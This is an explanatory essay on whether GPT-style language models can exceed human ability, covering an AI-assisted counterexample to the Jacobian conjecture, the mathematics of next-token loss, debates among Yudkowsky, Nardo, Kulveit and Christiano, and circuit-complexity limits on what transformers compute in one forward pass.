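# Can GPT-style networks exceed human intelligence? Limits in principle and in practice

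## What is a GPT-style network, and what could limit it?

A GPT-style network is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer", the name of a series of models that OpenAI began in 2018. Such networks, which include Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, are better known as large language models. They learn mostly from text that people wrote, and many people conclude from this that they cannot exceed human ability. The essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No* argues against that conclusion.

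The dispute gained a concrete case in July 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to work on the Jacobian conjecture. The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller had stated the conjecture in general form in 1939. It concerns maps that take in a few numbers and return equally many, each computed by a polynomial. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near a given point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space around any point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map must then undo it. Well-known mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, claimed proofs, but according to Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*, every proof contained an error.

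The conjecture is false. Alpöge posted this map:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),  y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the three points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the single point (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. A patient reader can confirm this by hand. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with the proof-checking program Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Finding the map was much harder than checking it. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) counts 1,329 coefficients of the determinant that must all be zero, while a general map of this degree consists of three polynomials with 120 adjustable coefficients each. He concludes that a brute-force search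 would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample.

Mathematicians differ on what the model contributed. Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University thinks the result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials" (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that no one-line prompt had produced the result and that such a search takes real insight (The Next Web, *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*). That leaves open how much of the insight was Alpöge's. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind holds that current models cannot make the leap to a truly new idea (Imperatrice, 2026, *« Les IA ne savent pas sauter »*).

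Still, the model can hardly have copied the answer. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, when questioned a day or two after the announcement, still replied that nobody had found a counterexample. The specialist Arno van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985, but he worked out a route to the counterexample using only elementary mathematics after he had seen the finished example (*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

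### From text to a prediction

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes their information into the current token's vector in those proportions. A second step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into one probability for each token in its vocabulary. Adjustable numbers called weights govern all these calculations, and a large model has billions of them.

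One run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces probabilities for the next token. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because the number of layers is fixed, every forward pass has the same number of successive steps, however hard the question is. A model gets more steps only by producing more tokens. A chain of thought, which is intermediate text that the model writes and then reads before it answers, provides these extra steps. Once the model has written down a number, every later pass can use it.

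### How training sets the weights

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the network predicts the next token over a broad collection of text. The measure of success is the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens, and p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Suppose the text is "12 × 34 = 408", each digit of the answer is one token, and the model gave the 4 a probability of 0.5, the 0 a probability of 0.25 and the 8 a probability of 0.8. The three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss on the answer is their average, 0.77. If the model had given the 0 a probability of 0.5 instead, the loss would have been 0.54. If it had given all three digits a probability of 1, the loss would have been zero. The formula measures only how well the predictions match the text,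 so if the writer had put 418 by mistake, a model would have had a lower loss by expecting the 1.

Gradient descent lowers this loss. For every weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the directions that lower it. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples, and the resulting network is called a base model.

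Developers then usually train the base model further, and much of that training is reinforcement learning. The model generates its own attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earned a reward more likely. When attempts can be checked automatically, by comparing a final number or running a program's tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR matters to whether there is a ceiling on a model's ability because the rewarded attempts need not resemble anything a person wrote.

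### Four places where a limit could lie

A claim that these networks cannot do something may be about the training objective, the architecture, the training process or the way people use the finished model. Grouping limits by cause is more useful than grouping them by stage, because different causes have different remedies. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the theory of language models into six stages, from data preparation to evaluation.

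The training objective sets a limit if a system without the ability in question would get the best possible score. This is the worry behind "it only predicts the next word", but it is easy to misapply. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* distinguishes what training rewards from what happens inside the trained network. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing algebra is thinking about algebra. The essay also cites Anthropic researchers' finding that, to predict line breaks, Claude tracks its position in a line using helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating them. Nobody designed this mechanism; it arose because it helped with prediction. So we can't tell from the objective alone how simple or elaborate the resulting mechanism is. Whether predicting human text rewards more-than-human ability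 is a separate question.

The architecture limits a network if no setting of the weights computes the required function. Expressivity refers to what some setting can compute. Training limits the network if a suitable setting exists but gradient descent does not reach it with feasible data and computation. This is a problem of learnability. What a network can express may differ greatly from what it can learn. A 1989 theorem established that neural networks can represent any continuous function, but ChatGPT arrived about 33 years later, by Gan and colleagues' count.

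Finally, a limit may come from how the network is used. The same weights can give different results depending on how much intermediate text the model may write, how many attempts it gets, whether it has a calculator and who is asking.

Multiplication of long numbers shows how easily one kind of limit can be mistaken for another. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny two-layer GPT-style network on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers. When the examples contained only the question and the answer, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. A larger network with 12 layers did no better.

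The same two-layer network can learn to multiply when it is trained differently. The experimenters first trained it on examples with the working written out (for 12 × 34, the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum), then deleted a little more of the working at each round until only the question and answer remained. It then got all 1,000 test products right without writing down any steps. Weights that can do this therefore exist, but ordinary training had not found them.

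The network had trouble with the middle digits. In 12 × 34, the last digit needs only one product, 2 × 4. The middle digit needs two, 1 × 4 and 2 × 3, which add up to 10, giving a digit of 0 and a carry of 1. With four-digit factors, a middle digit can depend on four such products plus whatever is carried from the right. Under ordinary training, the network quickly learned the outermost digits and then got stuck at a local optimum, where small changes to the weights bring no further improvement. When Bai and colleagues added a term to the loss that made the network keep track of the running sum, accuracy rose to 99%.

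Adding a term to the loss does, strictly, change the objective, but the old objective already gave its best score to perfect multiplication, since each product has exactly one right answer. The extra term made that solution easier to reach in training. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing the digits in a single row. It reports that a network needs only 321 parameters if the digit products are arranged in a two-dimensional grid and it processes them locally. That may well be the better way to build a multiplier, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the ordinary architecture can represent a solution for four digits. Neither result settles what happens as the numbers get longer and the number of layers stays fixed.

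Bai and colleagues note that some recent commercial models that multiply long numbers correctly may be calling a tool. Whether a model can multiply therefore depends on whether it is limited to a single forward pass, has room to write out steps, or has a calculator.

The same care applies to the Jacobian conjecture. A failure could come from any of the four sources, and further experiments would be needed to find out which, but a success shows that none of them prevented that particular result. The success doesn't settle how to divide the credit between Alpöge and the model. When Monash Lens published its account, Alpöge had not made public how he prompted the model or what it returned. The counterexample shows what a strong mathematician and Claude Fable 5 achieved together, and is much weaker evidence of what the model would have done alone.

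### What "human level" may mean

Researchers use the phrase for very different standards. The lower end is a typical person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing an AI system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and work under the same conditions with the same tools. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A scale by Morris and colleagues, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), rises from the 50th percentile of skilled adults through the 90th and 99th to a level above every human.

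AI can also be compared with groups of people. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, sets the threshold for artificial general intelligence at roughly the median person's performance on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The report fixes the year because human performance rises as tools improve. Without a fixed year, the experts could never lose if they were able to build a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

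A claim can be true by one of these standards and false by another. In a hypothetical exam covering ten subjects, each of ten specialists scores 95% in their own subject and 30% in each of the other nine, for an average of 36.5%. A model that scores 85% in every subject has a much higher average than any of the specialists, but it scores lower than the relevant specialist in every subject, and lower than the ten of them working as a team.

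Breadth also complicates the comparison with people. The two-layer network that multiplies four-digit numbers in one go would beat nearly anyone at mental arithmetic, but it can do nothing else. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that "human-level" generality is an ill-defined benchmark because human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities. That is a fair complaint about a single overall score, but it applies less to comparisons on a named task, where we can at least say who competed and with what help. From here on, unless qualified, "human level" means the performance of the best individual people at a given task.

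By that measure the Jacobian counterexample is above human level, with the reservation about Alpöge's share in it, because specialists had worked on the problem for decades and none had found such a map. It even surpasses what they had achieved collectively, though they never worked as one coordinated team. But the institutional standard assumes tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. That is well over 100,000 years of work, far more than has ever gone into the Jacobian conjecture. Such a team might well have found the counterexample, since it fits in a social media post and has an elementary derivation.

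## Does learning from human text cap a model at human ability?

Most people who expect a ceiling attribute it to the training objective. They reason that a network trained to predict what people write gains nothing by knowing or doing more than people can. If they are right, a network could still have superhuman abilities, but pretraining would never reward it for them.

Cleo Nardo's *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes and rejects the argument that learning from human text caps a model at human ability. According to the argument, a network could predict the internet by modeling the people who write it, so a faithful model of every writer would seem to be enough. Nobody knows the genome of the virus that will cause the next pandemic, so it doesn't appear in the text, and not knowing it doesn't make the network's predictions worse. The same is true of proofs beyond every living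 mathematician.

Some leading researchers hold views close to this. Fortune (2026) reports that David Silver, a reinforcement learning specialist who left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, considers language models powerful but constrained by human knowledge, and thinks that going beyond it will take a different method. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, summarized the argument before disputing it in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that if a system just learns to predict what people do, "you can only copy people".

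A faithful copy of each writer would not get the best possible score at predicting text, because the copy lacks information the writer had. Someone who writes "the sample melted at 114 degrees" has just looked at a thermometer, while a perfect copy of that person, shown only the words "the sample melted at", has to guess. The argument for a cap at human ability depends on the assumption that such a copy would get the best possible score.

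### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, based his reply on this difference in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). He begins with a list that probably exists somewhere on the internet, in which each line contains the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves.

Suppose the primes have two digits, the smaller comes first, and one line reads "8051, 83, 97". Whoever wrote it picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them. The network sees 8051 first and has to predict 83. There are 21 two-digit primes, so a network that spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of ln 21, or 3.04, if we count 83 as one token. A network that uses the size of 8051 can do better. The larger prime is at most 97, so the smaller is at least 83, and it can't exceed the square root of 8051, which is just under 90. That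 leaves only 83 and 89, and splitting its probability evenly between them lowers the loss to ln 2, or 0.69. A network that can divide rules out 89 and brings the loss to zero.

If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the writer still needs only one multiplication, but no published method would let an ordinary computer recover them from their product in a reasonable time. Yudkowsky says that a GPT won't be able to factor the products of large primes. His point is that no law prevents a text from requiring more intelligence to predict than to produce. The example depends on the product coming before its factors. If the line read "83, 97, 8051", the network would only need to multiply.

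Yudkowsky's second case uses a hash function, a program that scrambles a text into a short string of characters. A good hash function is quick to compute, but nobody has a practical way to reverse it. If a web page gives the hash first and the original text second, a network can predict the text reliably only by reversing the hash. He contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce examples that a second network can't tell from real ones. Such a system could choose any text, compute its hash and print the hash first. A GPT-style network has to predict the pair that is actually on the page, so being able to produce a plausible pair isn't enough.

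The hash case also cuts the other way, as a commenter under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* pointed out. Left to write such a pair by itself, a GPT-style network would print a random-looking hash and then some unrelated text, because it commits to the hash before it has a text to go with it. Any person with a hash program can produce a valid pair. So training on a harder task than the writer's doesn't guarantee a better writer. (A chain of thought would help here, since the model could choose the text before it printed the hash.)

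Reports of what happened are much more common than lists of primes and hashes. The results section of a scientific paper records what an experiment showed, and a news story records an event that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. The writers observed these outcomes and took notes, but a network predicting their words from the methods section or the previous day's news has to know how the experiment or event would turn out. A commenter under *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* remarked that if people could do this for experiments, they wouldn't have needed to run them. The commenter also wrote that perfectly predicting a record of share prices would take "insanely high levels of capability".

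The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the dangers of superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a historical version of the case in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* In its example, a network trained on texts up to 1601 must predict the positions of Mars that the astronomer Tycho Brahe wrote in his journal. Brahe never found the laws of planetary motion, which Johannes Kepler later worked out from Brahe's data. But finding them would lower the network's loss, because it could then predict where Brahe would next see Mars.

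This is a sound example of what the objective rewards, but it doesn't show how large the reward is. Astronomers in Kepler's time already had tables, built from combinations of circles, that usually placed the planets within a few degrees, so his ellipses would mainly improve the last digits of each entry. A network might also get those digits right without finding anything a physicist would recognise as a law. According to a note on the same page, language models trained on orbital trajectories fail to apply Newtonian mechanics.

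In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), Daniel Reeves applies the example to medicine, crediting Yudkowsky and Soares with the idea. Doctors write case notes on patients with a disease that nobody understands. One patient, a bat farmer, has a cough and later a fever. The doctor only has to record the fever, but a network that reads about the bats and the cough must predict it. A weak network can rely on "cough" and "fever" often occurring together. Reeves argues that as predictions become more accurate, the network eventually forms a theory of the disease, which would also let it predict which medicine will work.

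The last step is the least certain. A table of how often each symptom follows another would make many correct predictions, including the fever, without any account of what causes it. The network still has one advantage that doesn't depend on theory, because it learns from all the doctors' notes, while each doctor sees only some of the patients. Reeves concludes only that there is no clear ceiling on how smart language models could become, not that they are smarter than people.

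Sutskever had made the general point a few weeks before Yudkowsky's post. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, transcribed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he called text "a projection of the world" and argued that a network which predicts it well must learn something about the process that produced it. His example was predicting the culprit's name on the last page of a detective novel. The novelist chose the culprit before planting the clues, but the network gets the clues first, much as it gets 8051 before its factor 83. Yudkowsky, citing Sutskever, describes text as the shadow of the causal processes that produced it.

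The processes that produce human text include people's mistakes. Yudkowsky distinguishes imitating human error from predicting it, and compares the predictor to an actress who makes her character's mistakes at the right moments without being as prone to error herself. To predict a pupil's wrong answer, a network may well need to know the right answer, what the pupil misunderstands, and the signs that this pupil misunderstands it.

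Writers also have more time than the network does. A songwriter may spend an hour on a verse for a rap battle, choosing a rhyme and then working backwards to a line that leads up to it. The network is trained on only the finished verse, in order, and has one forward pass to predict each token. Yudkowsky guesses that GPT-4 has about 200 successive steps to predict what a person took hours or days to craft. The point holds for a scientific paper or a debugged program even though, as two readers objected, people also improvise raps. The training objective rewards a network for predicting immediately what the writer reached after several drafts. Whether a fixed number of layers can do the necessary computation is a question about the architecture.

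Nardo's own counterexample is the games on the internet that Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, played against itself. Even if people typed them in, a network that could play at Stockfish's level would predict the moves better and so have a lower loss. Nardo defines "learning chess" in two ways. Either some part of the weights works as a chess engine, or we could build a short, fast engine by repeatedly giving the network the start of a supposed Stockfish game and playing the move it predicts. Nardo doesn't claim that the architecture can do this. The example also proves less than the primes do, because a network that learned from Stockfish would only match its source.

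### What the loss rewards

A standard piece of mathematics makes the argument exact. Take some piece of text, and let p(x) be the true probability that token x follows it and q(x) the probability that the model assigns. Averaged over many occurrences, the loss is

expected loss = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x)  and  D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the next token, the uncertainty that remains for someone who has read the text so far and drawn every possible inference from it. The model can't change this term. The second, D(p‖q), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. It is never negative, because ln a ≤ a − 1 and therefore −D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ) ≤ Σ q(x) − Σ p(x) ≤ 0. It is zero only when q equals p. For a whole body of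 text, we average both terms over all contexts, weighted by how often each context occurs.

A pupil's arithmetic illustrates the two terms. Suppose that after "7 × 8 =" the pupil writes 56 nine times in ten and 54 once in ten. The entropy is 0.33. A model that gives 56 a probability of 0.99 and 54 a probability of 0.01 has an expected loss of 0.47, so the divergence is 0.14. The model incurs this extra loss because it gives the correct answer a higher probability than the pupil's actual rate of writing it. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, its loss would be at the minimum of 0.33.

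Now suppose that the pupil writes half the answers late at night and makes all the mistakes then, and that the page shows the time. The true probability of a mistake is 20% at night and zero during the day, and the average entropy falls to 0.25. A model that ignores the time still has a loss of 0.33, so it can reduce its loss further by learning when the pupil makes mistakes.

The formula has no term for who wrote the text or how capable they were. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true distribution, whether the next token came from a child, a chess engine or a thermometer. A skill that people lack therefore lowers the expected loss if it brings the model's probabilities closer to the true ones anywhere in the text. The pseudonymous writer janus draws the same conclusion about what a dataset can teach, in an essay quoted in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not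 Imitators*. Janus argues that the upper bound is set by the structure of the world behind all the examples together, not by the most capable single example, but adds that this knowledge may not be easy to extract.

The formula defines the minimum loss regardless of how much computation achieving it would take, so it doesn't guarantee that any network will. For example, the hash of an ordinary sentence practically determines the sentence, so the entropy of the sentence given its hash is close to zero, but nobody can compute the sentence from the hash. The gap between a real network's loss and the entropy may therefore include a great deal that no physical machine could ever learn to predict.

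Learning a rare skill may also barely lower the average loss. If one token in a billion is the first prime in a line like the one above, then learning to factorise perfectly instead of guessing evenly lowers the average loss by about three billionths. Training also uses a finite collection of text, so a network can lower its loss on a line it sees repeatedly by memorising the line, and it needs the skill only on new text.

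Even the best possible predictor would not normally produce superhuman text. If asked to continue the pupil's homework, it would write the pupil's wrong answer, 54, one time in ten. It would write a mathematician's proof the way mathematicians do, with an occasional gap. Its superhuman ability would show when facts about the world determined the next words, such as the result of an experiment it had never read about. For most other purposes, users would need some way to make it apply its knowledge instead of imitating a typical writer.

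In the interview with Patel, Sutskever suggested asking a sufficiently good network what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Such a person may not exist, but he thought the network could extrapolate from the data of ordinary people, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". When Patel asked where the extra insight would come from, Sutskever replied that a network that predicts people well has learned how their thoughts and ideas lead to their actions, and can apply this to someone with far greater mental ability.

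A 2023 commenter on *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* imagined a prompt announcing a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The commenter thought it conceivable that the network would go on to write a valid proof. The loss formula gives little support for this. In the text that a model of 2023 learned from, such announcements introduced mistaken proofs, jokes or fiction, so a perfect predictor of that text would most likely continue with one of these. A valid proof would have to come from how the network generalises to situations absent from its training text, which the formula doesn't cover.

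### What a limited network would learn

The argument is weakest where a text records people's decisions in the order they made them. A commenter called titotal, writing under Yudkowsky's post, imagined a very advanced GPT trained on every human game of chess, with all computer games removed. The network might model Magnus Carlsen's thinking superbly, but Stockfish would easily beat it, because the network would be learning human chess while Stockfish's designers aimed at good chess. Carlsen chose each move from the same position that the network sees, with no extra information about the game, so a perfect copy of him would predict his moves as well as anything could, apart from the difference in thinking time.

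Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give outcomes first. He argued that if the training text names the winner of each game before the moves, a good enough predictor will play superhuman chess when told that its side wins. He is right that the order matters, but knowing the winner helps less than he claims. If White wins half the games in the collection, learning that White won can at most double the probability of any particular game. Play found in one in a million human games would appear in at most two in a million of the network's games. The network might still have learned which moves lead to victory, and a program could use that knowledge to choose moves, but sampling from the network's predictions would mostly produce human-level chess.

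The most detailed criticism came from the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, who accepts that next-token prediction has no ceiling at human level. He objects to Yudkowsky's argument for this, especially the claim that a GPT's task is harder than "being an actual human". Brains also work partly by predicting sensory input. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison using predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts this input and adjusts itself when it is wrong. With unlimited resources, the brain's task is as hard as a GPT's. Perfectly predicting everything a person sees would require understanding everything that can be understood about the observable universe. Kulveit mentions a friend who helped to detect the Higgs boson and had to predict the combined output of vast numbers of particle collisions.

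Real predictors have limited resources, and Kulveit thinks they use them sparingly. He divides a person's errors into systematic and random ones. The most efficient way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that led to it, which means thinking somewhat as the person does. Predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers, and a limited network would do better to use its capacity elsewhere. He objects most strongly to Yudkowsky's example of a mind that can give a 20% probability to the next nonsense word someone is about to invent. He says such a mind would be so far beyond superintelligence that imagining it only confuses our intuitions about GPTs.

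For the same reason, Kulveit holds that we can learn very little about what a system will do from what its loss function would ideally reward. In the longer exchange under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, he offers his reader a million dollars to prove within five minutes that P ≠ NP, a famous unproven conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. The reward is large and the task is extremely hard, but the offer doesn't make the reader any more capable of doing it.

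Another participant answered that training changes a GPT after each failed prediction, whereas nobody operates on a person's brain after a mistake. Kulveit replied that brains also change when their predictions fail. It matters more whether a partly right answer lowers the loss. In the prime example, a rough sense of size cuts the loss from 3.04 to 0.69, so gradient descent can make progress before the network can factorise. With a good hash function, almost undoing the scrambling doesn't lower the loss. The million-dollar offer is like the hash, while predicting the course of a disease is like the primes. So Kulveit is right that a task's difficulty isn't enough to predict what a network will learn, but he gives no reason to think that partly right answers stop lowering the loss at human level.

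Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the task. His post answered people who think that imitating human text can't make an AI smarter than the text. Later in the discussion, another reader proposed that the task is harder than being human in the sense that it demands more skill than people actually have, as do chess and calculating the digits of pi. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* records Yudkowsky's answer, "I affirm this as my intended reading". Read this way, the claim is correct and fairly modest. Kulveit still considered the original reasoning invalid, though he didn't dispute that the objective keeps rewarding skill beyond the human level.

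Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that a GPT is best thought of as a predictor and would become much smarter than a human in the limit. But he doubted that we can infer much about systems far from perfection from the difficulty of perfect prediction. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, encrypted with RSA, a method that relies on the difficulty of factorising large numbers. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, which in one sense is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. Yet a player who ignores the encrypted message and picks at random wins a third of the time. If a trained system wins 33% of its games, we can't infer anything about its ability from the difficulty of perfect play. By the same reasoning, Christiano thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than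 performing at human level on the tasks humans face.

Christiano's second point is about where the ability comes from. A model can forecast how a news story will turn out by answering directly, or by predicting what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the step-by-step forecasts are better, much of the model's useful thinking comes from copying human steps, which work for the model for the same reason they work for people. If the direct forecasts are better, the model has knowledge or methods of its own. Christiano saw some of both in the models of 2023. They had absorbed tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but he expected imitating human reasoning to be the most useful way to apply them to most economically important tasks.

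This distinction affects whether there is a ceiling more than the difficulty of perfect prediction does. A model that reasons by copying human steps could still beat people by taking the steps faster, taking more of them or making fewer mistakes. It would have a harder time with a problem that needs a kind of step no person has written down. Christiano thought the distinction would disappear in the limit, where a model would be smart enough to predict people without relying on their reasoning, but he expected AI to transform the world well before then. Researchers therefore need to measure which method dominates in a given model.

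One commenter replied to Christiano that Yudkowsky's post was still useful. The commenter had met skilled Google engineers who believed that even enormous networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level, and the hash example changed their minds. The example refutes the claim that learning from human text necessarily limits a network to human ability, but it doesn't show how far any particular network will get.

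By 2024, developers were also using synthetic data and reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of what a model trained only to predict human text could do "academic". The reviewer still thought the question was good practice for harder ones, and preferred Nardo's essay, which claims less.

More recent arguments for a limit concern a shortage of useful text, or of ideas for using it, which can hold a model back even when the training objective would reward it for going further. *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* (Crouse, 2025) quotes Silver and fellow AI researcher Richard Sutton as writing that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge drawn from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". Sutskever argued in 2023 that next-token prediction could surpass people. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's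 November 2025 interview* (2025), he now describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research from 2026 onward.

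## What can a transformer compute?

Even where the training objective rewards a skill, a network can acquire it only if some setting of its weights computes the required function. Published results on which functions are possible seem to contradict each other because they concern different ways of running the same network. Some papers prove that transformers, the family that includes GPT-style networks, can compute anything that any computer can if they are allowed to write out intermediate steps. Others conclude that in a single forward pass, transformers can't reliably tell whether a path joins two points in a graph.

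### One forward pass has a fixed depth

The number of layers sets the number of successive steps in a forward pass, and a longer text only gives each layer more vectors to process in parallel. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a forward pass as a shallow circuit that longer inputs make wider but not deeper.

A circuit in this sense is a diagram of simple gates, each of which takes yes-or-no inputs and outputs a single yes or no. A threshold gate outputs yes if at least k of its inputs are yes. With k = 1 it is an OR gate, and with k equal to the number of inputs it is an AND gate. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and its size is the number of gates. A task belongs to the class TC0 if threshold circuits of one fixed depth solve it for every input length n, with size growing no faster than a fixed power of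 n, such as n² or n³. The smaller class AC0 allows only AND, OR and NOT gates.

TC0 includes finding the median of a list and multiplying two numbers of any length. Bai and colleagues' small network multiplied four-digit numbers in one pass, but that didn't settle whether a network could do the same with longer numbers. Fixed depth alone doesn't rule this out, because Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that networks with a fixed number of layers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors can grow longer with the input.

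*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) shows that a transformer can't compute anything in one pass that a threshold circuit of fixed depth can't. Attention forms weighted averages, and threshold circuits can do the necessary additions and divisions at a fixed depth. Stacking a fixed number of layers multiplies that depth by a constant, so it still doesn't grow with the text. The proof assumes that the network stores each number in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the text in tokens. For a million tokens, log₂ n is about 20, and 20 bits are just enough to give every position its own label.

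To conclude that a task is impossible in one pass, we also need to know that it lies outside TC0, and for most tasks of interest nobody can prove this. Researchers usually rely on the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1, the class of tasks that circuits can solve if each gate has at most two inputs but the depth may grow with log n. Suppose five cups in a row are rearranged n times according to a list, and the puzzle is to decide whether they all end up where they started. Barrington proved in 1986 that every task in NC1 can be recast as this puzzle, a result that Li and colleagues use. The conjecture is therefore equivalent to saying that no threshold circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size solve the puzzle for lists of every length.

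Most specialists believe the conjecture, but a proof seems far away. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that nobody has even ruled out that TC0 equals P, the class of tasks a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some power of n.

There is one limit that needs no conjecture. Chen, Peng and Wu proved in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) that a GPT-style network with L layers can't apply L functions one after another to a long enough input, if

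H × d × p ≤ n^(1/2^(4L)),

where H is the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations in a layer), d the length of the vectors and p the number of bits per number. With two layers the exponent is 1/256. Even for a tiny network whose product H × d × p is 1,000, the theorem applies only to texts of at least 10^768 tokens. It shows that fixed depth does impose a real limit, but says nothing about where that limit lies for a network anyone could build.

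### Following a chain of links

Suppose that a text lists one-way links between places,

F→P, W→F, D→W, M→D, T→M, B→T, R→B, K→R,

and asks where a traveller who starts at K will be after eight links. The answer is P, by way of R, B, T, M, D, W and F.

The simplest method uses one layer for each link. In the first layer, the vector at the end of the text, which holds K, attends to the link that starts at K and takes in R. In the second layer, it attends to the link that starts at R and takes in B. After eight layers it holds P, but a six-layer network would only reach W.

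A cleverer method doubles the distance at each layer. In the first layer, the vector for every link attends to the link that comes next on the route, all at the same time. K→R and R→B combine into a double step from K to B, while M→D and D→W combine into a double step from M to W. In the second layer the double steps combine into steps of four, from K to M and from M to P. The third layer joins these two, and K leads straight to P. Ten layers can cover 2¹⁰ = 1,024 links in this way. (The order of the list matters here. Attention in a GPT-style network only looks back, so each link has to come after the one it leads to.)

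Doubling lets ten layers follow a much longer chain, but 1,025 links would still be too many. Any fixed number of layers is too few for some chain. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) cites a result for the more general problem of deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph: depth proportional to log n is both necessary and sufficient.

A method that could follow chains of every length with a fixed number of layers would refute the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 are different. Each rearrangement of the five cups determines where the cup in each position goes next, so a single cup's route is a chain of links. A circuit that could follow any chain could therefore solve the puzzle by following all five cups.

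Trained networks don't necessarily find the doubling method. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes a network that runs the same layers in repeated rounds. For paths of up to eight links, it needed at least one round per link, and with one round fewer its accuracy fell to chance.

Writing the steps down removes the obstacle. The network first writes "R". The next forward pass reads the R, looks up one link and writes "B", and the pass after that looks up T. Each pass follows only one link, so the same few layers are enough for eight links or a thousand. Li and colleagues describe this as resetting the depth to zero, because a written token enters at the bottom of the network and passes through every layer again.

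The network has to write something useful, though. A row of dots would give later passes more tokens to work with but no intermediate results to build on. He and colleagues proved that replacing a chain with anything unrelated to its content lowers accuracy to what a circuit of fixed depth could achieve. In a version of the cup puzzle where the network must name the final arrangement out of 60 possible ones, it would be reduced to guessing, with a one in 60 chance of being right, if the list is long enough and the conjecture holds.

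### What a given number of steps adds

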